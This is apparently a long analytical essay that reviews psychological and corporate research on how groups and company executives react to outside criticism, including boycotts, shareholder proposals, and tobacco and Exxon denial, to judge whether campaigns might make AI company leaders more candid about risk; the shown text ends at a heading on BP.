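Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002), in *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*, found in three experiments that people responded better to the same criticism of their group when it came from a fellow member than from an outsider. Researchers call this the intergroup sensitivity effect. Hornsey and Imani (2004), in *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*, ran three more experiments to investigate why it happens. Outsiders' lack of experience with the group does not seem to be the reason. According to the University of Queensland's *It's ok if we say it, no one else can* (2004), Australians were just as defensive towards a foreign critic who had lived in Australia for years as towards one who had never been there.

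Thürmer and McCrea, who studied hostile reactions to outside critics in *Beyond motivated reasoning* (2018), described most of the classic studies as too small and reliant on questionnaires whose answers had no consequences. In 2021 they published a larger, preregistered experiment that found the effect again, in behaviour as well as in ratings. *The intergroup sensitivity effect among racial groups in the United States* (2023) also reports the effect among African American, European American and Latino university students.

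The 2021 experiment also included bystanders, who read criticism of a group they didn't belong to. These bystanders objected to outside critics even more than members of the criticised group did. Thürmer and McCrea think this suggests that people are enforcing a general rule against criticising other people's groups, rather than just defending their own. Geoffrey Miller's strategy of stigmatising AI companies depends on bystanders, some of whom may turn against the campaigners instead. Campaigners could reply that the public aren't bystanders, because human extinction would affect everyone. Whether people accept this probably depends on whether they already believe in the danger.

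*Outgroup criticism motivates hostile retribution* (Thürmer and McCrea, 2022) comes closest to studying retaliation. In five experiments with 656 people, participants neglected their own tasks to argue with outside critics. In five more, with 787 people, participants paid more to punish an outsider than to punish an insider who had made the same criticism. Neutral comments from outsiders didn't provoke this. Two large follow-up studies, which a journal had agreed to publish whatever the results, confirmed that people react more harshly to outsiders, although the findings didn't fit existing theories well. People who had another way to affirm their group put less effort into arguing. A campaigner who begins by acknowledging something the company has done well might therefore get a calmer answer, though none of the participants were running a company.

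To a chief executive, PauseAI is an outside group, and a campaigner who has spent ten years reading about AI safety may be no more welcome than the foreigner who had lived in Australia. The experiments predict that the executive would be more willing to listen to his own employees, or to the head of another AI company if he thinks of the industry as his group. The experiments don't show that he would then do what these critics ask.

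### Anger at the critic and better behaviour

Research on confronting prejudice offers the best evidence that people can resent criticism and still act on it. In 2006 Czopp, Monteith and Mark published three experiments in which White participants drew stereotyped conclusions about Black people and someone then confronted them about it. The researchers varied the confronter's hostility in the first experiment and the confronter's race, Black or White, in the second. Confronted participants thought worse of the confronter, especially a hostile one, but they also felt bad about themselves. They gave fewer stereotyped answers afterwards, regardless of the confronter's race or hostility. In the third experiment they also reported less prejudiced attitudes. *The Confronting Prejudiced Responses (CPR) Model* (2008) notes that people rebuked about something else didn't improve in the same way, so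 the content of the criticism mattered.

*Does Confronting Prejudice Reduce Intergroup Bias?* (Wood, Persson and colleagues, 2025) combined 91 results from 36 groups of participants. On average, confrontation reduced bias by 0.54 standard deviations, which would put the typical confronted person below about 70% of unconfronted people on a measure of bias. Hostility made no clear difference to the results. But results varied so much between studies that the effect in a new study could plausibly be anything from a slight increase in bias to a very large reduction.

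The average also comes from conditions unlike a protest. The typical participant was 19, and all but one of the samples came from the United States. Most researchers measured bias within minutes of a single private rebuke. Only three studies used public confrontation, and their combined effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the only field study, Munger used automated accounts to rebuke Twitter users for racial slurs and followed them for up to two months. The effect was again statistically indistinguishable from zero. Users cut back only when the rebuke seemed to come from a White person, which is in line with the research on insiders. Three studies are too few to show that public confrontation fails, but the most encouraging evidence for campaigners comes from private criticism, which they rarely use with executives.

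Confrontation is supposed to make people notice a gap between their standards and their behaviour, feel guilty, and hold back next time. According to a theory that Wood and colleagues describe, this happens only if people accept that the criticism is valid, though nobody has tested that condition directly. Most of the young Americans in these studies presumably agreed that racism was wrong. Kroeper, in *Expecting Prejudice Confrontation to Backfire*, points out that earlier researchers had always tested confrontation where norms of equality were strong. AI companies have no comparable norm against building AI. Their leaders tend to think they are doing the right thing, or at least less harm than a rival would, so telling them that their work is immoral may make them angry without making them feel guilty. Criticising them for breaking a safety promise has a better chance of working, because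 they set that standard themselves.

Participants also improved mainly by no longer giving stereotyped answers, while their scores on questionnaires about prejudiced beliefs hardly changed. An executive who responded in the same way to criticism of his rosy public statements would stop making them. That would be an improvement, but to be candid he would also have to discuss the risks.

### Reminding executives of their own words

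Campaigners often quote executives' past warnings back at them. Psychologists study a gentler form of this, called induced hypocrisy. The experimenter asks someone to publicly support a standard and then to recall times he failed to meet it. The contradiction is uncomfortable, and the most direct way to remove it is to behave better. A chief executive who signed the 2023 statement on extinction has already publicly supported a standard, which is the first step in these experiments.

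A protester's banner, however, is a much less friendly reminder than one's own memory, and the contradiction is less clear than campaigners suggest. The statement did not address whether its signatories should stop building AI. An executive can therefore resolve the tension by explaining that he builds AI because he worries about the danger and trusts his rivals less. This explanation is a form of bolstering, and he may sincerely believe it. A specific pledge, such as one to finish a certain test before releasing a model, is harder to reinterpret.

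He could also remove the contradiction by abandoning the standard. If critics quote every warning he gives against him, he has a reason to give fewer. Campaigners can reduce that risk by quoting an old warning to ask for the next step rather than as proof of bad faith.

### From volunteers to chief executives

Experimenters can make sure participants feel answerable to somebody, but a chief executive may not feel answerable to protesters at all. Knight argued in a comment on Soares's essay that shame works best on people who can't ignore it.

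*Do the Right Thing* reports one of the few accountability experiments with people at work. Account managers, researchers and creative staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Their reactions differed considerably from those in earlier laboratory studies. Accountability sometimes led them to stress whatever would be acceptable to the people they felt answerable to, rather than the most accurate information. For the head of an AI company, those people are likely to be investors, staff, customers and officials. A march might therefore have little direct effect but a large indirect one if it changed what those groups wanted to hear.

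These groups don't all want the same thing. Green and colleagues (2000), in *Coping with accountability cross-pressures*, studied people who had to answer to audiences with conflicting demands. The researchers distinguished trying to work out a complex compromise from easier ways of avoiding a decision, which were passing it to someone else, delaying it and leaving the situation. An executive can do any of these without getting angry, by saying that the decision belongs to governments, promising a policy next year or declining the interview. Deferring to governments is the hardest to judge, because an executive who calls for government power to halt AI development could sincerely think no company can stop alone, or could be avoiding a promise of his own.

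Companies also respond to criticism more slowly than the volunteers in experiments. A student reacts within minutes, while a company's statement may go through a press office and several lawyers for days. By then the chief executive may have calmed down, so the research on anger probably overstates how angry an official reply will be. The research applies better when the executive personally posts on social media or answers a heckler. Involving more people can also make a company more defensive. Lawyers have their own reasons to prefer silence, and a company can keep paying them to pursue a critic long after a student would have lost interest.

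Participants in these experiments usually faced one critic once, whereas the heads of the largest AI companies have faced the same accusations for years. Wood and colleagues found no evidence on whether the effects of repeated confrontations accumulate. Repetition might make an executive less resistant, or he might learn a standard answer and stop listening to the question.

An older experiment comes closer to a chief executive's position. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 study by Fox and Staw in which people had to decide how much to invest in a failing policy. They committed the most, and found it harder to admit a mistake, when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. If this holds for real executives, the type of pressure matters as much as the amount. A shareholder revolt threatens a chief executive's job, which a march outside the office doesn't usually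 do, and it makes his board more sceptical. It could therefore produce the stubbornness that Fox and Staw observed, even though shareholders have far more power over him than protesters do.

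## Statistical studies of companies targeted by campaigns

Boycotts and shareholder votes leave a public record, so researchers can study how large companies responded to campaigns instead of inferring it from laboratory experiments on students. Most of this research covers American companies between 1990 and 2009, and complaints about matters such as labour conditions, racial discrimination, animals and the environment. About a quarter of the boycotts that reached national newspapers won a concession. On average, boycotted companies also said more in public about their own good deeds, which differs from both the candour that some people expect of AI executives under pressure and the silence that others expect.

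### Which targets give in

Brayden King, who studies social movements at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, examined 133 boycotts that five national newspapers covered between 1990 and 2005. The boycotts targeted 177 companies, and about 25% led to a concession, according to the Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011).

Shoppers are slow to change their habits even when they agree with a boycott, which limits its direct effect on sales. King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, proposed that boycotts threaten companies indirectly, through the media, and found that boycotters won more concessions when the press paid more attention. Share prices fell by an average of 0.5% after a boycott was announced, and by a further 0.7% for each day of national coverage. King (2011) also found that coverage increased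 the disruption to a company's market, but that this disruption attracted little additional coverage.

It is hard to tell how much of this the coverage caused. Newspapers presumably give more space to serious complaints, and a company might concede because the complaint is serious, regardless of the coverage.

McDonnell, King and Soule (2015), in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, found a similar concession rate, 22.4%, among 210 boycotts of 300 large American companies between 1993 and 2009. The rate for all boycotts is probably lower, because neither collection includes boycotts that no newspaper noticed. They also point out that recording only whether a company conceded groups companies that ignored a boycott with companies that fought it. The rate doesn't show how many of the three-quarters that didn't concede retaliated, or whether the companies that conceded kept their word.

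Boycotts of companies near the top of Fortune magazine's "Most Admired" list got 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts of companies that weren't on it. King advised admired companies to concede early, before the coverage builds. According to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, he has also suggested that each campaign may lose force because so many groups now target companies, and that a company might do better to "wait it out". An AI company that gets a new open letter every few weeks could easily conclude the same.

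### Good news about something else

In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) examined whether companies respond to boycotts by publicizing their support for good causes, a response that a count of concessions would miss. They studied 221 cases in which a boycott reported between 1990 and 2005 targeted a publicly traded company. For each case, they counted the press releases in which the company associated itself with a good cause, such as disaster relief, education or the arts, in the six months before and the six months after the boycott was announced.

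Companies in general might have been issuing more of these releases by the end of the period, so McDonnell and King compared each target with a similar company. They randomly drew three companies from those among the 500 largest that had the same standing as the target in Fortune's ranking. They kept the one that had previously issued the number of such releases closest to the target's.

| Average number of good-cause press releases | Six months before | Six months after |
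|---|---|---|
| Boycotted companies | 2.42 | 3.37 |
| Matched companies | 2.61 | 2.41 |

The last figure is the total for both groups minus the boycotted companies' releases. Boycotted companies issued about one more release than before, while the matched companies issued slightly fewer. In McDonnell and King's statistical model, which also allows for each company's other press releases, the relative increase is a little over half.

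Companies put out more of these releases after a boycott, but none of the releases mentioned it. The releases were no longer than earlier ones, and the companies were no more likely to donate money. They issued about as many press releases on other subjects as before, an average of 53 compared with 54, so there is no sign that they withdrew from public life.

A press release about a targeted company's unrelated good works is a symbolic response, meaning a statement or gesture that improves the company's image without meeting the demand. The company talks more than before but concedes nothing. McDonnell and King argue that such releases are attractive because a direct defence draws attention to the accusation and treats it as worth answering. They illustrate the threat to a company's image with a boycott of Heinz over dolphins killed by tuna fishing. The head of the Earth Island Institute,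 which ran the boycott, wanted people to associate a company that sold itself as caring with the slaughter of dolphins. He didn't claim that the boycott would noticeably reduce Heinz's sales. A press release about children's health would have repaired some of the damage to Heinz's image without mentioning dolphins.

McDonnell and King counted companies' press releases about good causes, but didn't track what the companies said about the practice in dispute. Their results are therefore evidence against general silence after a boycott, but leave open whether the targets said less about the disputed practice. An AI company could similarly respond to a march about extinction by announcing a tool for cancer doctors. The total number of its public statements would rise, but the number about catastrophic risk would stay the same, or fall if the company had also stopped discussing the subject.

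Another weakness of the comparison is that McDonnell and King matched companies on size, reputation and past press releases, but not on whether they had just been through a scandal. Boycotts often follow an embarrassing event, such as the racially offensive commercial that led the Rainbow/PUSH Coalition to boycott Toyota in 2001. A company might respond to such an event with cheerful news even if nobody called a boycott.

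### Who talks most about its good deeds

Across the 221 cases, each additional newspaper article about a boycott was associated with 12% more press releases from the company about good causes. Companies in the top third of Fortune's ranking issued these releases at a 30% higher rate than companies in the middle third. McDonnell and King attribute this to admired companies having more to lose.

Companies that had issued more such releases before the boycott were also more likely to issue many afterwards. For a company missing from Fortune's ranking, the chance of issuing four or more after the boycott was less than 1% if it had issued none before, and nearly 70% if it had issued ten. For a highly ranked company, the corresponding chances were 8% and just over 50%. McDonnell and King take this as evidence that companies under threat fall back on what their publicity staff already know how to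 do.

The figures, though, are better evidence that publicity habits persist than that practised companies react more strongly to campaigns. They count only releases issued after the boycott, so a company that went from ten to four would count as having responded, even though it had cut back.

Among companies with the longest records of publicising good deeds, the admired ones were the least likely to reach four press releases. McDonnell and King think these companies felt protected by what they had already done, or expected little benefit from doing more. They inferred this from the pattern of press releases and did not interview executives. If they are right, an AI company that has spent years presenting itself as the responsible one might respond to a campaign with less publicity than its rivals, because it believes its reputation will protect it. Protesters would see this as indifference,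 and a researcher might see it as withdrawal.

### Shareholders who ask about risk

Demands that a company disclose a risk are closer to what AI campaigners want than most boycotts are. In the United States during the years that McDonnell and colleagues studied, anyone who had held $2,000 of a company's shares for a year could submit a proposal for a vote at its annual meeting. Campaign groups bought shares to do this, and in 2010 People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) reported owning shares in more than 80 companies. These proposals almost never pass. Of the 1,181 submitted to the 250 largest companies between 2006 and 2014, only four won a majority, and directors can usually ignore even a majority. The proposals are mostly meant to bring an issue to the attention of managers and investors.

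A company can agree to a shareholder's proposal, in which case the shareholder withdraws it, or let it go to a vote. It can also ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, for permission to leave the proposal off the ballot. Until 2009 the SEC let companies exclude proposals asking for assessments of environmental risk. Mead Corporation and Willamette Industries excluded such proposals in 2001. General Electric, Eastman Kodak and Tyco International each allowed a vote on an environmental proposal anyway, and in 2003 Gillette agreed to a proposal about environmental risk before it reached a vote. Companies under the same rules therefore responded differently to similar proposals, but these individual cases don't show how often each response occurred.

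McDonnell and colleagues followed 300 companies chosen at random from those that had appeared in the Fortune 500 between 1993 and 2009. They recorded when each company first published a report on its social responsibility and when it first set up a board committee to oversee it. Companies that faced more boycotts and shareholder proposals in one year were more likely to take each of these steps in the next. When the researchers separated the two kinds of pressure, proposals predicted reports and boycotts predicted committees, although a further analysis also linked proposals to committees. They argue that proposals make investors worry about risk, and a report can reassure them, while boycotts threaten a company's reputation, which a committee can protect by dealing with critics before they go to the newspapers.

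Most companies that began reporting had not just been asked for a report. McDonnell and colleagues found 194 shareholder proposals that asked for a report or for more disclosure in an existing one, but only three cases where a company published its first report in the year after such a proposal. Many of the companies already published reports and were being asked to add to them, so the success rate isn't three in 194. Companies that began reporting without a recent request seem to have been responding to a general sense of being under attack.

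The researchers recorded whether a report existed but didn't assess its contents, so a company that disclosed its worst failures would count the same as one that published only flattering material. The results are good evidence that pressure precedes formal disclosure, but they don't show that the disclosure was candid. Lyon and Maxwell's model of selective disclosure gives a reason to suspect that some of it wasn't.

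### When a gesture gives critics a foothold

Symbolic responses can have unintended consequences for a company. McDonnell and colleagues scored each company's receptiveness to shareholder proposals from −1 (it tried to exclude all of them) to 1 (it agreed to all of them). A company that agreed to three proposals and tried to exclude a fourth would score 0.375. For each of 121 first-time adoptions of a report or committee, they then paired the adopting company with one that had looked equally likely to adopt one that year but hadn't.

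The adopters and their matched companies had been about equally receptive before the adoption. Afterwards the adopters were more receptive, and the difference was still there four years later. Part of it arose because the matched companies became less receptive, so in some cases a committee or report may have kept a company from becoming less receptive rather than making it more receptive.

McDonnell and colleagues argue that outsiders can check the claims in a company's report, and can blame directors on a committee for problems they were supposed to watch. Nike is their main example. For decades it resisted complaints about sweatshops, and its director of compliance later summarised the early attitude as "we don't own the factories". After protests at more than 40 universities with Nike contracts, the company adopted a code of conduct in 1999 and audited its factories more than 600 times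 over the next five years. In 2001 it began publishing an annual report and set up a committee of four independent directors. By 2015 it had agreed to all but two of the social proposals shareholders had submitted over 20 years.

Nike was under attack throughout, which fits the idea that pressure changed it, but a new chief executive who was friendlier to activists could also have set up a committee and accepted more proposals. McDonnell and colleagues found that adopters' ratings for social responsibility didn't rise at the same time. That makes a general change in attitude less likely, although the ratings may not reflect the attitudes of senior executives. The result is also awkward for campaigners, because the companies became easier to deal with without any measured improvement in their conduct.

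For AI campaigners, this is a reason not to dismiss a safety report or an oversight committee just because a company created it to protect its image. Once these exist, critics can quote the report and question the committee's members. But the committee would have to be independent enough to embarrass the company. The four directors at Nike, for example, didn't work for the people they oversaw.

### Companies that join a boycott of someone else

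Some frequently targeted companies take part in activism themselves. In 2004, Nordstrom, H&M and other retailers joined PETA's boycott over shearing practices in the Australian wool industry. In 2008, Walmart worked with activists and cotton importers to protest against child labour in Uzbekistan. Both examples come from strategy+business' *When Companies Become Social Activists*, which describes an early version of McDonnell's research on the subject.

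In *Radical Repertoires*, McDonnell used records of the campaigns against 300 large companies between 1993 and 2007 to examine when companies sponsor boycotts like these and what happens next. The sponsors were chronic targets that were losing ground to activists, especially those whose reputations had suffered. Activists challenged these companies significantly less often after they sponsored a boycott. McDonnell suggests that companies use the tactic to win allies among the people who might otherwise attack them.

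A company that faces fewer challenges after joining a boycott may not be treating its own workers any better. Joining may not even have caused the fall, because a company that joins when attacks on it are at their worst could expect some of them to die down anyway. Joining a boycott is a form of defence that involves speaking out. Walmart could condemn child labour without discussing complaints about its own conduct. Similarly, an AI company that publicly supported a campaign against a rival's reckless release would be warning about danger, but it would not be fully candid unless it also discussed its own part in that danger.

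### Companies that see a rival attacked

A campaign may also change companies it never targets. Amer and Bonardi (2023), in *Firms, activist attacks, and the forward-looking management of reputational risks*, studied the 350 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange at the end of 2012. They used 0-to-100 ratings of each company's environmental performance from 2001 to 2011 and a British consumer group's database of boycotts, campaigns and published criticism. They examined how a company's rating changed after activists attacked another company in its industry, adjusting for attacks on the company itself.

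For each rival attacked, a company's rating was on average about 1.7 points higher two years later, but this figure varied widely among companies. Amer and Bonardi divided companies into three groups by how they compared with others in their industry.

| Position in the industry | Change in rating two years after an attack on a rival | Likelihood of being attacked, compared with the bottom third |
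|---|---|---|
| Top third | No detectable change | 4.1 times |
| Middle third | 5.8 points higher | 2.2 times |
| Bottom third | No detectable change | – |

Amer and Bonardi explain the pattern by what each group could gain from improving its record. Improvement can protect a company from future attacks or soften the damage, but it also makes the company a more tempting target. The worst performers wouldn't get much protection, because nobody would believe in their sudden concern for the environment. The best already have a good reputation, and drawing more attention to it could expose them to charges of hypocrisy. Global Exchange, a human rights group that wanted coffee companies to adopt fair trade, targeted Starbucks for this reason. Its fair trade director said that the company's claims of social responsibility opened "the door for us to target them". Companies in the middle can improve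 without becoming the obvious target.

The result for the middle group is fairly solid. The plausible range is roughly 2 to 10 points. Amer and Bonardi tested three groups at three intervals, which gave them nine chances to find an effect by luck, but the result is still statistically significant after correcting for that. The lack of a result in the bottom and top groups is less certain. The bottom group had only 50 companies, and some companies in the top group may have been too close to the maximum score to rise much. Amer and Bonardi also sorted companies by their typical rating over the whole period, so a poor performer that improved a lot after an attack could have ended up in the middle group because of that improvement. The sample was drawn from the largest companies at the end of 2012, so it leaves out those that had collapsed or shrunk before then.

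Earlier research also found that companies respond when campaigners target others in their industry. Amer and Bonardi cite Reid and Toffel's 2009 study of shareholder activism, along with studies of boycotts, negative press and online campaigns. If this holds for AI, a march might change the target's competitors more than the target itself, because marchers would be most likely to target the best performer, which might be among the least likely to change.

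### Why the choice of targets matters

Campaigners don't choose companies at random, and this affects every comparison between targets and other companies. Suppose half the companies in an industry have sympathetic executives and a 40% chance of publishing a risk report this year, while the other half have unsympathetic executives and a 10% chance. Campaigners target only the sympathetic half, and the campaign has no effect. At the end of the year, about 40% of the targets have published reports, compared with about 10% of the others, so the campaign appears to have quadrupled the publication rate. If campaigners had targeted the unsympathetic half instead, the same campaign would appear to have made companies less likely to publish.

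The British activists in Amer and Bonardi's data mostly targeted companies with good environmental performance. By contrast, among the 300 American companies that McDonnell and colleagues studied, those that had fought shareholder proposals faced the most boycotts and further proposals. These companies were also the largest and the most often in the news, so campaigners may have targeted them more for their size than for their resistance. Studies of AI companies have the same problem, because campaigners don't choose their targets at random.

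Matching accounts for differences that researchers can measure, such as size and reputation, but not for whether a chief executive was privately open to persuasion. McDonnell and King tried another correction in their analysis of which targets reacted most. They estimated each company's chance of attracting a boycott, partly from how often campaigners had boycotted it and its industry in the previous five years, and adjusted for that chance. The results hardly changed. This correction works only if past boycotts affect a company's current press releases solely by making another boycott more likely. That is doubtful, because McDonnell and King themselves suggest that companies such as Walmart and Nike have learned from frequent attacks how to publicise their good deeds. However, they found no correlation between past boycotts and the number of releases, which supports their approach.

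Studies of boycotts omit some of the most responsive companies, because a company that gives in after a private letter never faces the boycott that would have followed. Comparing targeted companies with their rivals is also a problem, because the rivals may respond to the campaign too. McDonnell and King chose not to match companies by industry partly for this reason. When they did match 50 of their cases this way, the results were similar. The rivals' press releases about good causes fell slightly, from 2.10 to 1.86, so at least in press releases, rivals showed little sign of reacting.

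### Image, disclosure and practice counted separately

McDonnell and King found that admired companies responded more than others, while Amer and Bonardi found no response among the best environmental performers. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the studies measured different things. Fortune's ranking reflects the opinions of executives and analysts, not environmental performance, and issuing press releases is much easier than cleaning up a factory. A company could respond to a boycott with publicity without changing its operations.

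The most consistent finding is that targeted companies do more to promote their image. Boycotted companies publicised more good deeds than similar companies did, and the increase appeared with two different comparison groups. Shareholder pressure also tended to come before a company's first social responsibility report, but none of the studies measured how frank these reports were. The evidence that companies changed their practices is more mixed. Some targets conceded and some of their rivals improved, but most publicised boycotts ended without a concession, and the companies that became more receptive to shareholders didn't get better ratings for their conduct.

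None of the researchers counted what companies said about the harm they were accused of causing, which is needed to judge their candour. The studies do show that extra publicity after a campaign is weak evidence of candour, and that a company's first report is better evidence only if someone reads it.

The increase in good-cause publicity appeared within six months of a boycott, while companies in the middle of their industry took two years to improve after an attack on a rival. The weeks after a march are therefore when an AI company's statements are most likely to be image-making, and its practices have had little time to change.

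## Tobacco and oil: industries that denied, and companies that broke with them

Lawsuits, leaks and journalists have made public decades of internal documents from tobacco and oil companies, so historians can compare what a company knew about a hazard with what it told its customers. These documents are better evidence than press releases and board committees, which don't show what the executives who approved them believed. Most large companies in both industries denied the hazard for decades, but Liggett in tobacco and BP in oil broke with the rest while selling much the same product.

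### Cigarettes, 1950 to 1994

Studies published in 1950 found a strong link between smoking and lung cancer. Reader's Digest reported it to a general audience in December 1952, and Life magazine did so a year later, according to Dahiya and Yermack's *Wealth Creation and Destruction from Brooke Group's Tobacco Litigation Strategy* (1999). A smoker filed the first lawsuit in March 1954, and more than 100 others followed.

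In January 1954 the tobacco companies ran a newspaper advertisement, known as the Frank Statement, which announced a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. The heads of the biggest American tobacco companies founded the committee with John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced them that they would do better to fund science than to shun it, and that they could use it to sow doubt by amplifying researchers who were sceptical that smoking caused disease.

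In 1954 a tobacco company could honestly doubt findings that were less than four years old. But paying to promote that doubt meant rejecting the evidence before the new research was finished. At this stage the pressure came mainly from scientists and magazines, whose reports gave smokers a reason to quit. The executives were protecting sales, and would have had the same reason to do so if everyone had been polite to them.

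The tobacco companies treated the smokers who sued them much more harshly. They defended every case regardless of cost, investigated plaintiffs' personal habits and medical histories, and pursued every appeal. Most plaintiffs' lawyers would be paid only if they won, so they bore the expense themselves and usually dropped the case. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds later said the company won by making the other side spend all its money. No jury awarded damages in a smoker's case until *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*, which began in the 1980s. An appeals court overturned the $400,000 award, and the plaintiffs ran out of money and gave up after eight years.

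Lawsuits also gave companies a reason to deny that smoking was addictive. Their lawyers argued that smokers had freely chosen to take the risk, which is hard to argue if smokers are addicted. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* quotes an internal memo from the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, which called the claim of addiction "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have". An executive who admitted that smoking was addictive would have helped everyone suing his company or its rivals.

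In April 1994 tobacco executives testified to Congress that they didn't believe smoking was addictive. "I believe nicotine is not addictive," said Edward Horrigan, then head of Liggett. The Justice Department later investigated whether the executives had committed perjury.

Denial had been the companies' best legal defence, but it had already begun to expose them to lawsuits. Congress had required health warnings on cigarette packets since the 1960s, and companies had persuaded courts that the warnings shielded them from many suits. In 1992 the Supreme Court let smokers sue if they had evidence that a company had concealed or misrepresented what it knew. Meanwhile, a paralegal had taken internal documents from Brown & Williamson, another cigarette maker, and copies had arrived unannounced at a professor's office in San Francisco.

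### Why Liggett admitted it

Liggett was the smallest of the five leading American cigarette makers, with less than 2% of the market. Bennett LeBow, a financier, had bought it in 1986 for $137 million, nearly all of it borrowed, and controlled it through Brooke Group. On 13 March 1996 he agreed to settle a class action by smokers against the whole industry. Within two days he had also settled with five states that wanted tobacco companies to repay the cost of treating sick smokers.

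The first deal was cheap. One of the payments, 5% of pretax profits, would have come to about $550,000 on the previous year's figures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Agrees to Settle a Health Suit*. The settlement would lapse if the other companies fought the lawsuits and won, according to a question-and-answer article in the same newspaper (1996). LeBow was trying to take over the much larger RJR Nabisco at the time and hoped the terms would impress its shareholders, but they voted against him that April.

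A year later, on 20 March 1997, Liggett acknowledged that smoking causes cancer and heart disease, that nicotine is addictive and that the industry marketed cigarettes to minors. The company promised to print addiction warnings on its packets and to follow federal limits on youth marketing that the rest of the industry was fighting in court. It also agreed to pay a quarter of its pretax profits into a settlement fund for 25 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Company Admits Smoking Leads to Cancer*. Profits had been about $8 million the year before, so a quarter would have been about $2 million. The states cared more about the evidence. Liggett agreed to cooperate in suits against other companies, including by providing internal documents and letting its employees testify, according to the New York Times' *Cigarette Maker Admits That Smoking Can Cause Cancer* (1997).

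The states had asked for candour, among other things. *Precedent setting tobacco settlement announced* (Washington State Attorney General, 1997) says that Washington's attorney general had sued partly "to get the industry to tell the truth". PBS reports that the states wanted LeBow to admit that nicotine was addictive, and that he wanted the settlement to cover every case brought by an individual smoker. LeBow feared that losing to even one state would bankrupt the company. He made the admission and got protection from the lawsuits.

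Dahiya and Yermack explain why LeBow was the one to make the trade. The industry's defence worked only if every company kept to it, because each held documents that could ruin it for the others. The companies with the most sales got most of the benefit, so Liggett got very little. Liggett was also so deeply in debt that its lenders would bear much of the loss if abandoning the defence went badly. With LeBow's help, the states could win enormous sums from the larger companies, so they could be lenient with him. Dahiya and Yermack are surprised that the other companies didn't anticipate this. Philip Morris, at least, knew Liggett was short of money, because it had been paying part of Liggett's legal fees.

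In the two days after the March 1996 announcements, the other tobacco companies lost more than $7 billion in market value, while Brooke Group gained $30 million, a rise of nearly 20% after adjusting for movements in the wider market. The pattern was similar over a longer period, though it also reflects other events.

| Investment of $1.00 on 1 August 1995 | Value on 30 September 1999 |
|---|---|
| Brooke Group (Liggett) | $4.35 |
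| S&P 500 index | $2.28 |
| Philip Morris | $1.71 |
| RJR Nabisco | $1.28 |
| Loews (Lorillard) | $1.22 |

On the day of the 1997 settlement, four of the other tobacco companies got a North Carolina judge to bar Liggett from handing over documents they considered privileged. They also released a 1993 transcript in which LeBow said under oath that he didn't believe tobacco was addictive and answered "I don't know" when asked whether smoking caused lung cancer.

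They meant the transcript to discredit him, but it undermines the whole industry's earlier testimony. The medical evidence was already overwhelming in 1993, but LeBow's legal position changed over the next four years. This suggests that a tobacco executive's stated views on cancer depended a good deal on the legal consequences of stating them.

Liggett kept selling cigarettes. Business Insurance's *Tobacco company breaks ranks* (1997) pointed out that the settlement let the company keep making a product it admitted was dangerous. The admission still changed the industry, because the documents and the threat of more defections helped push the larger companies to settle too.

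### Philip Morris follows, slowly

Philip Morris, the market leader, said Liggett's settlement "changes nothing". Seven months later it told a Senate committee that nicotine had "mild pharmacological effects" and that smoking was addictive "under some definitions". It still insisted that a proper definition must include intoxication and physical withdrawal. But it promised not to debate the point in public, so that people would hear one consistent message from health authorities.

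Philip Morris had been contradicting smokers' doctors, so its silence, once it promised to stop talking, was an improvement. If it had been warning smokers, they would have lost those warnings. The promise had an exception for lawsuits, where an admission would have been most expensive.

In November 1998 Philip Morris and the other major tobacco companies settled with 46 states for $206 billion over 25 years. According to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, unprecedented legal losses and collapsing public opinion had prompted Philip Morris to change tactics, and after the settlement its leaders came to see advantages in admitting that smoking was addictive. The company also began paying for programmes to help young people quit. McDaniel, Lown and Malone (2017), in *It doesn't seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, read its internal documents from 1998 to 2005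 and traced its interest in these programmes to concerns about regulation.

The tobacco industry made its fullest public statements on a judge's orders. The Justice Department sued the companies for racketeering in 1999, and in 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ordered them to tell the public about their deceptions on addiction, second-hand smoke, "light" cigarettes and other subjects. The companies fought the order for years. The statements first appeared in newspapers and on prime-time television in November 2017 (*Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*), 63 years after the Frank Statement.

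### What Exxon projected and what it said

Exxon's own scientists studied global warming before most people had heard of it. In 1977 one of them, James Black, briefed the company's top management on the greenhouse effect. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, went through more than 100 internal documents and scientific papers from the company and its staff. They found 16 temperature projections in 12 documents dated from 1977 to 2003, and compared them with what happened. (Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999 to form ExxonMobil.)

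Between 63% and 83% of the projections proved accurate, depending on how the researchers counted and whether they allowed for differences between expected and actual emissions. The average projected warming was 0.20°C a decade, compared with 0.19°C in projections by academic and government scientists. Company scientists also estimated when human-caused warming would first be detectable against natural variation. Their median estimate was 2000, give or take five years, and the UN's climate panel announced the detection in 1995.

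Exxon's executives told the public something different. A 1988 internal memo set out a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. Lee Raymond, then chief executive, said in 1999 that projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the climate would differ between carbon dioxide levels of 450 and 600 parts per million, because the models weren't good enough. In a 1982 projection by Exxon staff, the difference is 1.3°C.

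Honest scientists also emphasise uncertainty, so the company's public statements should be compared with how much uncertainty its own staff saw. Supran and colleagues put the uncertainty in the staff's projections at 21% either way, close to the 16% in independent scientists' projections. None of the projections allowed for burning fossil fuels to cause no warming.

Five of the 12 Exxon documents were publicly available scientific papers, so company scientists were candid in journals while executives cast doubt in press releases and interviews. Two of the three researchers have given expert help in some of the lawsuits against oil companies, but the researchers publish their methods and figures, and the quotations from executives are on record. ExxonMobil replied, as reported in *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*, that its understanding had developed along with that of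 the wider scientific community. The projections roughly support this, which makes the executives' public statements harder to explain.

### BP breaks with the oil industry

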